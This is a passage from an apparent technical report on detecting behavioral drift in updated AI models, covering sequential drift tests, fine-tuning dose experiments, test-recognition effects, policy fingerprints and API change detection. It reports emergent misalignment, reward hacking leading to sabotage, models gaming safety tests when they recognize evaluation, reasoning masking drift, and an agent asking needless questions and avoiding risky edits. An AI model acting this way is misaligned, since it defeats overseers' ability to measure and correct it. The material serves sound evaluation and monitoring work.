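In this formula, b and b′ are the two versions' scores on the same prompt, and φ is a small neural network that turns a score into a number between −½ and ½. The distance is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network can produce. Because φ can respond to any feature of the distribution, the test can detect a change that leaves the average score unchanged, such as a shift from mildly toxic answers to a mixture of harmless and very toxic ones.

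The test statistic is the wealth W of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the versions differ. After each prompt, the test updates it:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The network that places each bet has learned only from earlier prompts. If H₀ is true, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of W ever reaching 1/α is therefore at most α. For a 5% false alarm rate, the operator reports a change when W reaches 20, and can check after every prompt without weakening the guarantee.

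For example, suppose 10% of the old version's answers are toxic and 30% of the new version's, and that ε is 0. A reasonable bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when only the new version's answer is toxic and by 0.5 when only the old version's is. If the answers are independent, the first outcome occurs on 27% of prompts (0.9 × 0.3) and the second on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). The logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.27 ln 1.5 + 0.07 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.061 per prompt, so the wealth takes about 49 prompts to reach 20, plus however many the network needs to learn the bet. If nothing had changed, the two outcomes would be equally common and the bet would gain nothing on average.

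A stricter threshold requires relatively few additional prompts. An operator that ships 34 versions a week could set the false alarm rate at 0.1%, which raises the threshold to 1,000 and the number of prompts in the example to about 113. It should then get a false alarm at most about once every 29 weeks.

Richter and colleagues also prove that the test will eventually detect any distance above the tolerance, as long as the network learns well enough. That condition can fail for distances very close to the tolerance. The logarithm of the wealth cannot grow faster on average than ln(1 + D) − ε. For a tolerance ε of 0.076 and a distance D of 0.078, this limit is negative, so the test would probably never detect the change even though it exceeds the tolerance.

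To see how many prompts the test needs in practice, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a smaller set of examples. They saved 10 checkpoints of each model along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm in under 5% of runs, though this estimate is rough because there were only 24 runs per model. In a separate trial on translation, they used a few-shot prompt (one with worked examples) to set the tolerance, and the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

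The test's weak point is its tolerance, ε. Richter and colleagues suggest setting ε to the distance produced by a harmless change, such as different sampling settings, which gave a distance of 0.0038 for Llama 3. But their distance estimates for two of the corrupted checkpoints kept rising as the network got more data, until the data ran out. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only for a particular network and a stated amount of data. The test also covers only behaviors for which the operator has a scorer, and Richter and colleagues do not expect it to find changes confined to rare inputs.

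### Questions beyond the topic of the update

An operator that has updated a coding model has reason to test more than its coding. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and all five versions became more toxic. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

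Kaplan summarizes work by Betley and colleagues that found a much stranger side effect. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and gave it no other instruction. The model then answered unrelated questions with claims such as "AI should enslave humanity". Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as written for educational purposes.

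Unintended training can do this too. According to Kaplan, a model studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments, roughly as Composer did when it broke its tool calls. The model became misaligned on six evaluations, including sabotage tests. The researchers then gave it further safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterward it looked fine on the chat evaluations, but it was still misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. Test questions that resemble the safety training may therefore measure little more than whether that training worked on similar questions. For a coding agent, the test questions should include tasks with files and tools.

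None of this shows that Composer or any other commercial product became misaligned in this way, and some models resist emergent misalignment. Its rate in open models is often below 1%, which makes changes hard to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Betley and colleagues' evaluation had eight questions. Asking each one hundreds of times gives precise rates for those questions, but we learn little from this about the rates for other questions.

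### Testing the test with known doses

Kaplan wanted to find the smallest drift that a set of questions can reliably detect. He needed models that had drifted by known amounts, so he fine-tuned two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Each training set contained 6,000 medical questions with answers, but he varied the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose, from none to all.

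None of Kaplan's main test questions was about medicine. Thirty tested what he calls self-interest, asking whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed. Another 30 asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these had six paraphrases. A third set was 35 plainly harmful requests that the model should refuse. Each model answered everything twice, and a larger language model scored the answers as aligned or not.

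The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Harmless fine-tuning also changes behavior. After training on correct advice, Llama's refusal rate on the harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Kaplan's baseline isolates the effect of the harmful content, which helps to find a cause. An operator deciding whether to release an update also needs to know the total change from the version in service.

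Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model, where the true drift is zero. On the questions about self-interest, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected with a 5% false alarm rate. The other two sets of questions gave 1 of 40 and none of 40. An operator can run this test on any version it already has, and probably should before trusting any alarm.

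The smallest drift the test could detect on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, because their answers varied more. Detecting a 5-point drift there would have taken 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. A better scorer would hardly have helped, since scoring errors accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for most of the rest.

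### The drift that reasoning hid

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed almost unaffected by the harmful training. At a 75% dose, its aligned answers on self-interest fell by 1.2 points, which was too little to detect. The drop became detectable only at 90%. Kaplan then turned reasoning off and asked the same models the same questions.

| Harmful share of training data | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
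|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 7% | 54% | 100% |

Each row uses the same weights in both conditions, so the training had clearly changed the model at 75%, but the change didn't appear in answers that followed reasoning. A second scorer, which graded answers from 1 to 7, didn't detect it either. Llama, which never reasons before answering, drifted steadily as the dose increased.

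For the last column, Kaplan measured how far Qwen's activations had moved along a direction that separates responses showing power-seeking from responses that do not. The figures are percentages of the movement at a 100% dose. At a 75% dose, the activations had moved most of that distance, in line with the answers given without reasoning.

However, the internal reading would have been a poor alarm on its own. Fine-tuning on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content moved it further, even though the correct advice did not make Qwen's answers on self-interest any worse. The reading showed that the model had changed, but only a comparison with harmless training showed that the change was bad. Two training runs on identical data also differed by 16% of the full movement, so the 20% reading at the lowest dose in the table is barely distinguishable from noise.

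Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the fall was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, a limit Kaplan set that usually cut the model off before it had finished. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less than reasoning did, and that result is uncertain.

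Kaplan found little sign that the model had reasoned its way to a bad position and then written a good answer to cover it. Under 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, though his scorer had been validated only on answers. He thinks it more likely that reasoning let the original safety training take effect again, or that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, had mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning also pushed every version toward the top of the scale, which left less room for differences. This ceiling may explain part of the effect, but it can't account for a gap of 30 points.

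The gap might have been much smaller if the harmful examples had included reasoning, which Kaplan did not test. A system that learns from its own live sessions may therefore behave differently. The study also covers only two small models, and most doses had a single training run. The comparisons with reasoning turned on used different server sessions, which alone could shift results by about 3 points. A shift of that size is too small to affect the main finding, but it makes the smaller differences in the first column meaningless.

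Kaplan's advice to test with reasoning both on and off, and to report the difference, still seems sound because operators do change how much a model reasons. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, though there is no evidence that the change exposed any hidden drift. If a model's good conduct depends on its reasoning, reducing that reasoning to save money can change the model's strategy without changing its weights.

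He also tried to produce drift through context alone. Before each test question, he placed 100 medical exchanges in the conversation, written as if the unmodified Qwen had given the answers. Even when all 100 answers were harmful, the share of aligned answers on self-interest stayed within 1 point of the share with correct examples, and Qwen gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it answered. But it left 55 of 790 test questions and 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, compared with none when the examples were correct. A test that scored only completed answers would have shown no change. Kaplan ran this trial only with reasoning on, which hid much of the drift in his other experiments, so it is weak evidence that harmful context has no effect.

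### Why one overall score misses drift

Kaplan chose his questions based on a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behavior. He compared the original Qwen with a version trained entirely on harmful advice. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but it fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on accepting oversight, although the second figure was borderline.

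Averaging dilutes changes like these. If two of seven equally weighted behaviors fall by 18 and 16 points and the others stay the same, the overall score falls by about 5. Based on the confidence interval in the preliminary run, the minimum detectable drift in the overall score is roughly 7.6 points, so the test would usually have missed that drop. The overall score can also stay level if one behavior improves while another gets worse, which is likely when a system swaps one strategy for another.

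As with live monitoring, more measures mean more false alarms. Seven independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have about a 30% chance of producing at least one. Each score is also based on fewer questions, and picking out the largest change afterward exaggerates it, because chance has usually added to it. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviors that had changed and measured them again. The fall in self-interest was then 12 points instead of 18. An operator can do the same by routinely running a short test of many behaviors, then using a longer test with new questions for any that seem to have changed.

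### Finding changes nobody thought to ask about

Every test so far starts from a list of behaviors. Cursor would have needed a reason to test for unnecessary clarifying questions before Composer started asking them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that collects answers first and then has a language model propose what differs.

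The method sorts a large bank of prompts into groups by topic, and both versions answer every prompt. It divides each group into two sets. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and writes a hypothesis in plain words, such as that the new version gives shorter and vaguer answers.

A hypothesis like this may just be a plausible story about 20 examples, so the method tests it on the second set. Another model reads the hypothesis and a single answer, without being told which version wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version or the other. If the hypothesis captures a real difference, the two versions' answers will get different ratings. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that the ratings correctly order two random answers, one from each version. Guessing gives 0.5. Because they test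 many hypotheses, they apply a correction to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the hypotheses accepted.

They first tested whether the method could recover differences they had planted. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, then ran the method on prompts about other subjects. Across 36 personas with four runs each, at least one accepted hypothesis identified the persona every time. This standard is lenient, since each run had up to 35 chances to meet it. A more informative measure is the share of prompt groups that revealed the persona, which averaged 65%. However, a persona affects nearly every answer, so it is easier to detect than a strategy that appears only in certain situations.

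The trials on real modifications are closer to the problem an operator faces. In one, Pope and colleagues changed 10 facts stored in the weights of a Llama 3 model. A standard test of the model's attitudes, which measures only whether it would answer yes or no, showed almost no change. Their method found that the edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits involved Albania's capital. Nobody would have thought to monitor for mentions of Albania. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

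Another trial showed that an operator can miss a change by using the wrong prompts. The method compared a Llama 2 model with a version that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It found no differences with 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. With 50 groups of prompts that asked the models to complete statements about people and other subjects, it found about 10 differences, mostly signs that the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. These differences were slight, with an average AUC of 0.59.

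An accepted hypothesis can still be partly wrong. If it lists four differences and one of them is enough to tell the versions apart, it can pass even if the other three are mistaken. Pope and colleagues acknowledge this and treat hypotheses as leads for further testing. Each hypothesis costs about 9 cents to generate and validate, so the 200 in one of their full comparisons would cost around $18. They recommend the method for audits after a change, not for continuous monitoring. It can miss rare failures because it focuses on typical answers, but it might well catch a habit like Composer's if the prompts included enough risky edits.

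### When a model recognizes the test

All these tests assume that a model treats a test question as it would treat the same request from a user. This assumption is becoming harder to defend. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The ability to recognize tests has also spread quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching American models in a few months. Kaplan mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

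A drift test may miss a change in how a model treats real users if both versions behave well whenever they recognize a test. It can also show a false improvement if the new version recognizes tests more often. Suppose a model behaves badly on 10% of real requests but on only 2% of requests it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20% of the test questions, the measured rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. If the next version recognizes 80% of them, the rate falls to 3.6%, even though it treats users the same as before.

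Kaplan's questions were easy to recognize as test questions. Two language models rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. He found no sign that this had affected his results. Among the 30 self-interest questions, answers to those that looked most like tests drifted about as much as answers to the others. On 11 to 15% of questions, Qwen's reasoning mentioned being tested, both before and after the medical training. Mentions were most common, at 75%, in the trial with 100 harmful examples in the context, where the answers showed no measurable drift.

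These checks are reassuring about accidental drift in small models, but indirect. Counting mentions misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. The last result could mean that recognition had no effect or that it kept the answers good. Kaplan says his experiments do not cover a model that hides drift deliberately. He also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behavior changes little when the models say they are being tested. The size of the effect probably varies a lot between models, so an operator can't assume that a result from one applies to its own.

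OpenAI takes test questions from real traffic, using a method called Deployment Simulation. It removes the old model's last reply from recent conversations and has the candidate model write a new one. OpenAI then searches the new replies for unfamiliar failures and estimates how often each kind of bad behavior would occur after release. Once the model is in service, the company can check these estimates by taking the same measurements on live traffic. A consistent gap between the two would suggest that the model behaves differently in the simulation.

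OpenAI has also studied whether outsiders who lack such traffic could use public conversations instead. It sampled about 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share, and had five of its recent models write new final replies. It then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior and compared the results with those from recent private traffic. People who share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and the way people use AI may have changed since the chats took place, so an operator that keeps its own logs has better material than any public collection.

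Recorded conversations still have gaps. They show what users asked the old version, and an agent's tools and files may have changed since. A request that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000, so someone still has to write test questions for rare situations. Real traffic can therefore supplement a fixed set of questions but can't replace it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using both, along with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment.

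An operator who distrusts its test results may find that live monitoring is becoming less reliable too. The monitor is typically another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehavior are weakening.

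## Policy fingerprints and tests of whether the model is the same

Most of the tests in the previous section need a scorer that can recognize a particular behavior. An operator can do without one by recording what a system does in a few chosen situations and checking whether a later version does the same. Researchers call this record a *fingerprint* and, when it describes a policy, they call the chosen situations *probing states*.

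The method began in reinforcement learning, with a different purpose. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, wanted a neural network that could predict a policy's average score without running it. Feeding it the policy's weights works poorly, because there can be a huge number of them and a flat list loses the relations between layers. Instead, they showed the policy n probing states and joined the resulting action probabilities into one vector:

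F(π) = [π(· | s₁), π(· | s₂), …, π(· | sₙ)]

Here π(· | s₁) lists the probability of every action in state s₁. With 10 probing states and 4 actions, the fingerprint has 40 numbers, however large the policy is. The probing states start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the predictor so that a policy's actions in those states become highly informative about its score.

In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) compare policy fingerprinting to a teacher learning which questions to ask students and how to grade the answers. They could copy a near-optimal policy from its actions in just 3 learned probing states for Swimmer and 5 for Hopper, two simulated robots that learn to swim and hop. But each robot has a simple body and only one way of moving to master, and the main experiments used 200 probing states. A coding agent faces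 far more varied situations, so a handful of states is unlikely to describe its policy.

### Comparing two fingerprints

To compare two versions of a policy, an operator can measure how much probability has moved between actions in each state. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, use this formula:

W(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

The result is 0 if the two versions act identically in state s and 1 if they never choose the same action. Averaging it over the probing states gives a single distance between the fingerprints.

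Suppose a coding agent can either edit a file or ask a question, and an update has made it avoid risky edits, as Composer once did.

| Probing state | Old version edits | New version edits | Distance W |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: fix a spelling mistake | 96% | 95% | 0.01 |
| s₂: an ambiguous request | 20% | 18% | 0.02 |
| s₃: a clear request for a risky edit | 85% | 25% | 0.60 |

The average distance is 0.21, and almost all of it comes from s₃. An operator who had chosen only the first two states would have found an average of 0.015 and concluded that the policy had not changed.

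Adding more states helps only if the operator checks each one separately. An agent can word the same question in many ways, so the operator usually has to estimate these probabilities by running each version repeatedly from the same state. With 50 runs per version, an unchanged state where the agent edits 85% of the time will show a distance of about 0.06 by chance. If s₃ is averaged with 199 such states, its change raises the average by less than 0.003, which is about as much as the average varies from one comparison to the next, even though the distance at s₃ itself is ten times what chance would produce.

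Some distance is also normal when nothing of interest has changed. Schaul and colleagues studied agents that learned to play Atari games and always took the action with the highest estimated value. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Late in training, when the score had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. They call this *policy churn*. When they asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

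The exact rates probably don't apply to language models. In an agent that always takes its top choice, a tiny change in two close estimates can flip the action, which counts as a distance of 1. The same change would produce only a tiny distance in a model that samples its actions. But an operator still needs to know how far apart ordinary successive versions are before treating any distance as a sign of a new strategy.

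### Comparing samples of text

A language model doesn't choose from a short list of actions, so most researchers have compared the text it produces. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether an API, the interface through which customers use a hosted model, gives the same distribution of answers as a reference. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same API at an earlier date.

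The test collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. Two long answers almost never match exactly, so it measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. It then calculates

distance = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, so the distance is close to zero. To find how large the distance can get by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly draw two samples from the reference model and compare them.

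With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions altered in ways a provider might choose. Some were quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save money, and others had a hidden statistical watermark in their text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model served by a particular provider) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published. The answers from one provider's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

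In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and tested it by having it continue passages from Wikipedia. After only one pass through the code, the test detected the change more than half the time. As in Richter and colleagues' experiments, training on one subject had shifted the model's answers on others. The test prompts therefore don't need to be related to the update, but a positive result is almost no help in working out what the update was about.

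### Tracking log probabilities

Text is inefficient evidence because it shows only which tokens the model sampled. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that these log probabilities can reveal a change from a one-letter prompt, "x", and a single token of output.

The log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, for the reasons that Cassano gave, so the method averages them. It sends the prompt N times in each of two periods and calculates

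S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where m is the number of different tokens returned, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. Suppose three tokens average −0.40, −1.50 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.43, −1.42 and −3.10 in the second. The differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.10, so S is 0.07.

A permutation test then shows whether 0.07 is more than noise. It pools the answers from both periods, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of N, and recalculates S. If the model hasn't changed, the real split is one of many equally likely ones. If 2 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of at least 0.07, the p-value is 0.002, and the operator can conclude that something has changed.

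Chauvin and colleagues made 290 variants of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights, or deleting some weights. They compared their method with model equality testing and with a benchmark test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC measures how well each test separates changed models from unchanged ones.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
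|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark test | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the main advantage over the benchmark is lower cost. The difference in accuracy was clearer on small changes, and log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less.

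The costs assume hourly sampling at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Judging by the token counts, they cover only one answer per prompt each hour, but each test compares two sets of 10 answers. An operator would therefore wait 10 hours for a full set of new answers, and a system like Composer could change twice in that time. Collecting 10 new answers per prompt every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

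Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. The live monitor was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, it reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so 37 is probably an undercount. Nobody confirmed the changes. The researchers named four providers they had contacted. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly.

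The method also depends on providers returning log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned them.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model begins to start with the same token every time.

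The mathematics is easiest to follow with only two tokens. A language model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If g is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature, the probability of the leading token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose an update changes the gap by a small amount δ. The probability then changes by about δ × p(1 − p)/T, which is the signal. The noise comes from sampling: a single answer is either the leading token or it isn't, and the variance of that outcome is p(1 − p). Dividing the square of the signal by the variance gives the sensitivity of one answer:

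sensitivity = δ² × p(1 − p) / T²

As the temperature T approaches zero, the sensitivity grows without limit if there is a tie and falls to zero if there isn't. With a tie, g is 0 and p is ½ at every temperature, so the sensitivity is δ²/(4T²). Without a tie, p(1 − p) is roughly e^(−g/T), which shrinks much faster than T².

| Temperature | Sensitivity ÷ δ², exact tie | Sensitivity ÷ δ², gap of 1 |
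|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

For example, suppose an update widens the gap by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, one of two tied tokens goes from 50% to 52.5%, which would take thousands of answers to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.05, it goes from 50% to 88%. If the gap was already 1, the leading token's probability at 0.05 is above 99.9999% both before and after the update, so no practical number of answers would reveal the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for small changes, with any number of tied tokens and almost every direction in which the weights could move. A large change could reverse the order of two tokens that weren't tied, which even a few answers would reveal.

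Exact ties should almost never happen, but computers round numbers and results vary between runs, so near-ties behave like ties. B3IT finds them by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping any that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and later checks need only three new answers to each.

On variants of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider's public change log confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for one Mistral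 model to a larger model.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator using B3IT may have to find new border inputs after each change to a model, because the old ties may have gone. On most endpoints the search takes under 1,500 requests. That is manageable if a model changes twice a year, but a system with 34 versions a week would need up to about 50,000 requests a week just to keep the test working. The paper's own system, Stability Monitor, avoids the search by using the same prompts for every model, though each fingerprint takes 800 short requests.

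### Changes that are not strategies

Identity tests respond to anything that affects a model's output, including faults and repairs. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier. Another provider's version of the same model triggered an alarm on nearly every fingerprint, while the version from the model's creator triggered none.

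Anthropic had a more serious case in August and early September 2025, when three bugs in its serving systems intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline first looked like normal variation. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) notes that one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and that its effects grew in the last week. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Like the later Claude Code bug, they changed the model's behavior without giving it a new strategy.

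An identity test might have missed these faults, because most requests still received normal answers. If 16% of answers come from a faulty server, the distance W between the observed distribution and the normal one is only 16% of what it would be if all of them did. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for a similar problem, where a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The test looks for individual answers that remain unusual for the advertised model, because a substitute model adds such answers. An honest provider's settings, such as temperature or a default system prompt, also change the outputs, but they tend to shift all the answers together.

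Hidden system prompts cause false alarms too. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of five small models fixed and tested each with three system prompts. Model equality testing reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases. For three of the five models, a single space as the prompt was enough to produce this result. *AgentProv* counts these results as errors because it aims to detect whether a provider has swapped the model. An operator might not count them as errors, since a new system prompt can change an agent's behavior as much as new weights can.

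Of these methods, AgentProv comes closest to a policy fingerprint for a language model. It puts an agent in 20 situations and records which tool the agent calls. Each situation offers several tools that do the same job, such as calendars from different companies, in random order. The fingerprint is the share of calls that go to each tool, and the distance between two fingerprints is the sum of their squared differences. This sum can be broken down by situation, so an operator can see where two versions differ most. In the experiment with system prompts, AgentProv raised a false alarm in only 1 of 15 cases.

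With 50 calls per situation, AgentProv also distinguished all 630 pairs drawn from 36 models, for well under $1 per audit. With only 5 calls per situation, it distinguished 66% of pairs using 20 situations and 69% using 60, so repeating each situation helped more than adding new ones. This is probably true only when models differ in most situations, as these did, because if a new strategy appears in only one kind of situation, repeating the others won't reveal it.

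AgentProv's choice of situations also limits what it can show about strategy. A model that switches from one calendar to an equivalent one has changed its policy, but few operators would call that a new strategy. Composer could also have started avoiding risky edits while still choosing the same calendars. AgentProv also has difficulty detecting mixtures of models, and it missed the change when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o for half of the requests.

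### Finding updates that nobody recorded

Log probability tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning, so it would probably raise an alarm after every release of a system like Composer, which its developer updates every day. Each alarm would be correct, because the model had changed, but it wouldn't help the operator decide whether the agent's conduct had changed too. The size of S wouldn't help either, because S describes the first token after the letter "x". An update that changes how the agent handles customers' files could produce a smaller S than a harmless update.

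Identity tests are still useful for checking the update record. If an operator samples the system every hour and compares the alarms with its release log, an alarm between two releases means that something changed without an entry. A release with no alarm might mean that the new version never reached the servers. The same test can confirm that a rollback worked or that a frozen baseline copy hasn't changed. It won't detect adaptation through notes or memory unless the test prompts go through the same memory as live requests.

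Customers of outside suppliers have the most to gain from these tests, because they often have no reliable record. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers with public APIs disclose. All nine offered dated or numbered version names, but only two published a central list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety evaluations. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage outside testing, so customers may want to read the contract before they start monitoring.

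A supplier's own labels may not reliably show whether a model has changed. OpenAI's older API returns a field called system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 readings. Each name, including those with a fixed date, returned between 37 and 223 different values. An operator who treated every new value as an update would have to investigate constantly.

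Most of these values probably reflect differences in hardware or software that hardly affect the answers. In 2025, log probability tracking found no changes on any of 19 OpenAI endpoints, including one of the dated models that Ristea and Mavroudis later studied. The two studies covered different months, though, and the live monitor could detect only large changes. Because the values change so often and the monitor rarely raises an alarm, neither is a good substitute for a supplier's change log.

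### Finding the states where strategies differ

To learn whether a strategy has changed, an operator needs to probe the model in states where the old and new strategies lead to different actions, like s₃ in the earlier example. But choosing these states in advance, like choosing test questions, requires some idea of what the new strategy will be.

Harb and colleagues' learned probing states don't solve the problem of detecting a quiet change in strategy. Training selects states that help predict a policy's score. A quiet change doesn't affect that score, so the predictor can ignore the states where the old and new strategies differ without becoming less accurate.

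A random sample of states from past traffic will often miss a rare difference, as a sample of recorded conversations does. If two versions act differently in 0.1% of situations, 200 random states have only an 18% chance of including one. Even then, the operator needs enough runs from that state to notice the difference.

A better method is to find the states where the two versions disagree. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) does this for agents in two simulated settings, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a highway with traffic. One agent acts, and the method records what the other would have done in each state. When they disagree, the second agent acts for a few steps, and the simulator then returns to the point of disagreement. Afterward the agents swap roles, because the one in control determines which states they reach.

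This procedure doesn't require predicting the new strategy, but it requires both versions and a simulator that can rewind. An operator of a coding agent could approximate it fairly closely by restoring saved copies of a project and running the old and new checkpoints from the same point. Customers who rent a model usually can't do this, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

The search can also turn up more disagreements than anyone can read. If churn in a language model resembled churn in the Atari agents, thousands of recorded situations would contain hundreds of disagreements, most meaningless. Amitai and Amir rank disagreements by following both agents for several steps and comparing the value of the states they reach. A car that overtakes on the left and one that overtakes on the right soon end up in nearly the same place, so their disagreement ranks low.

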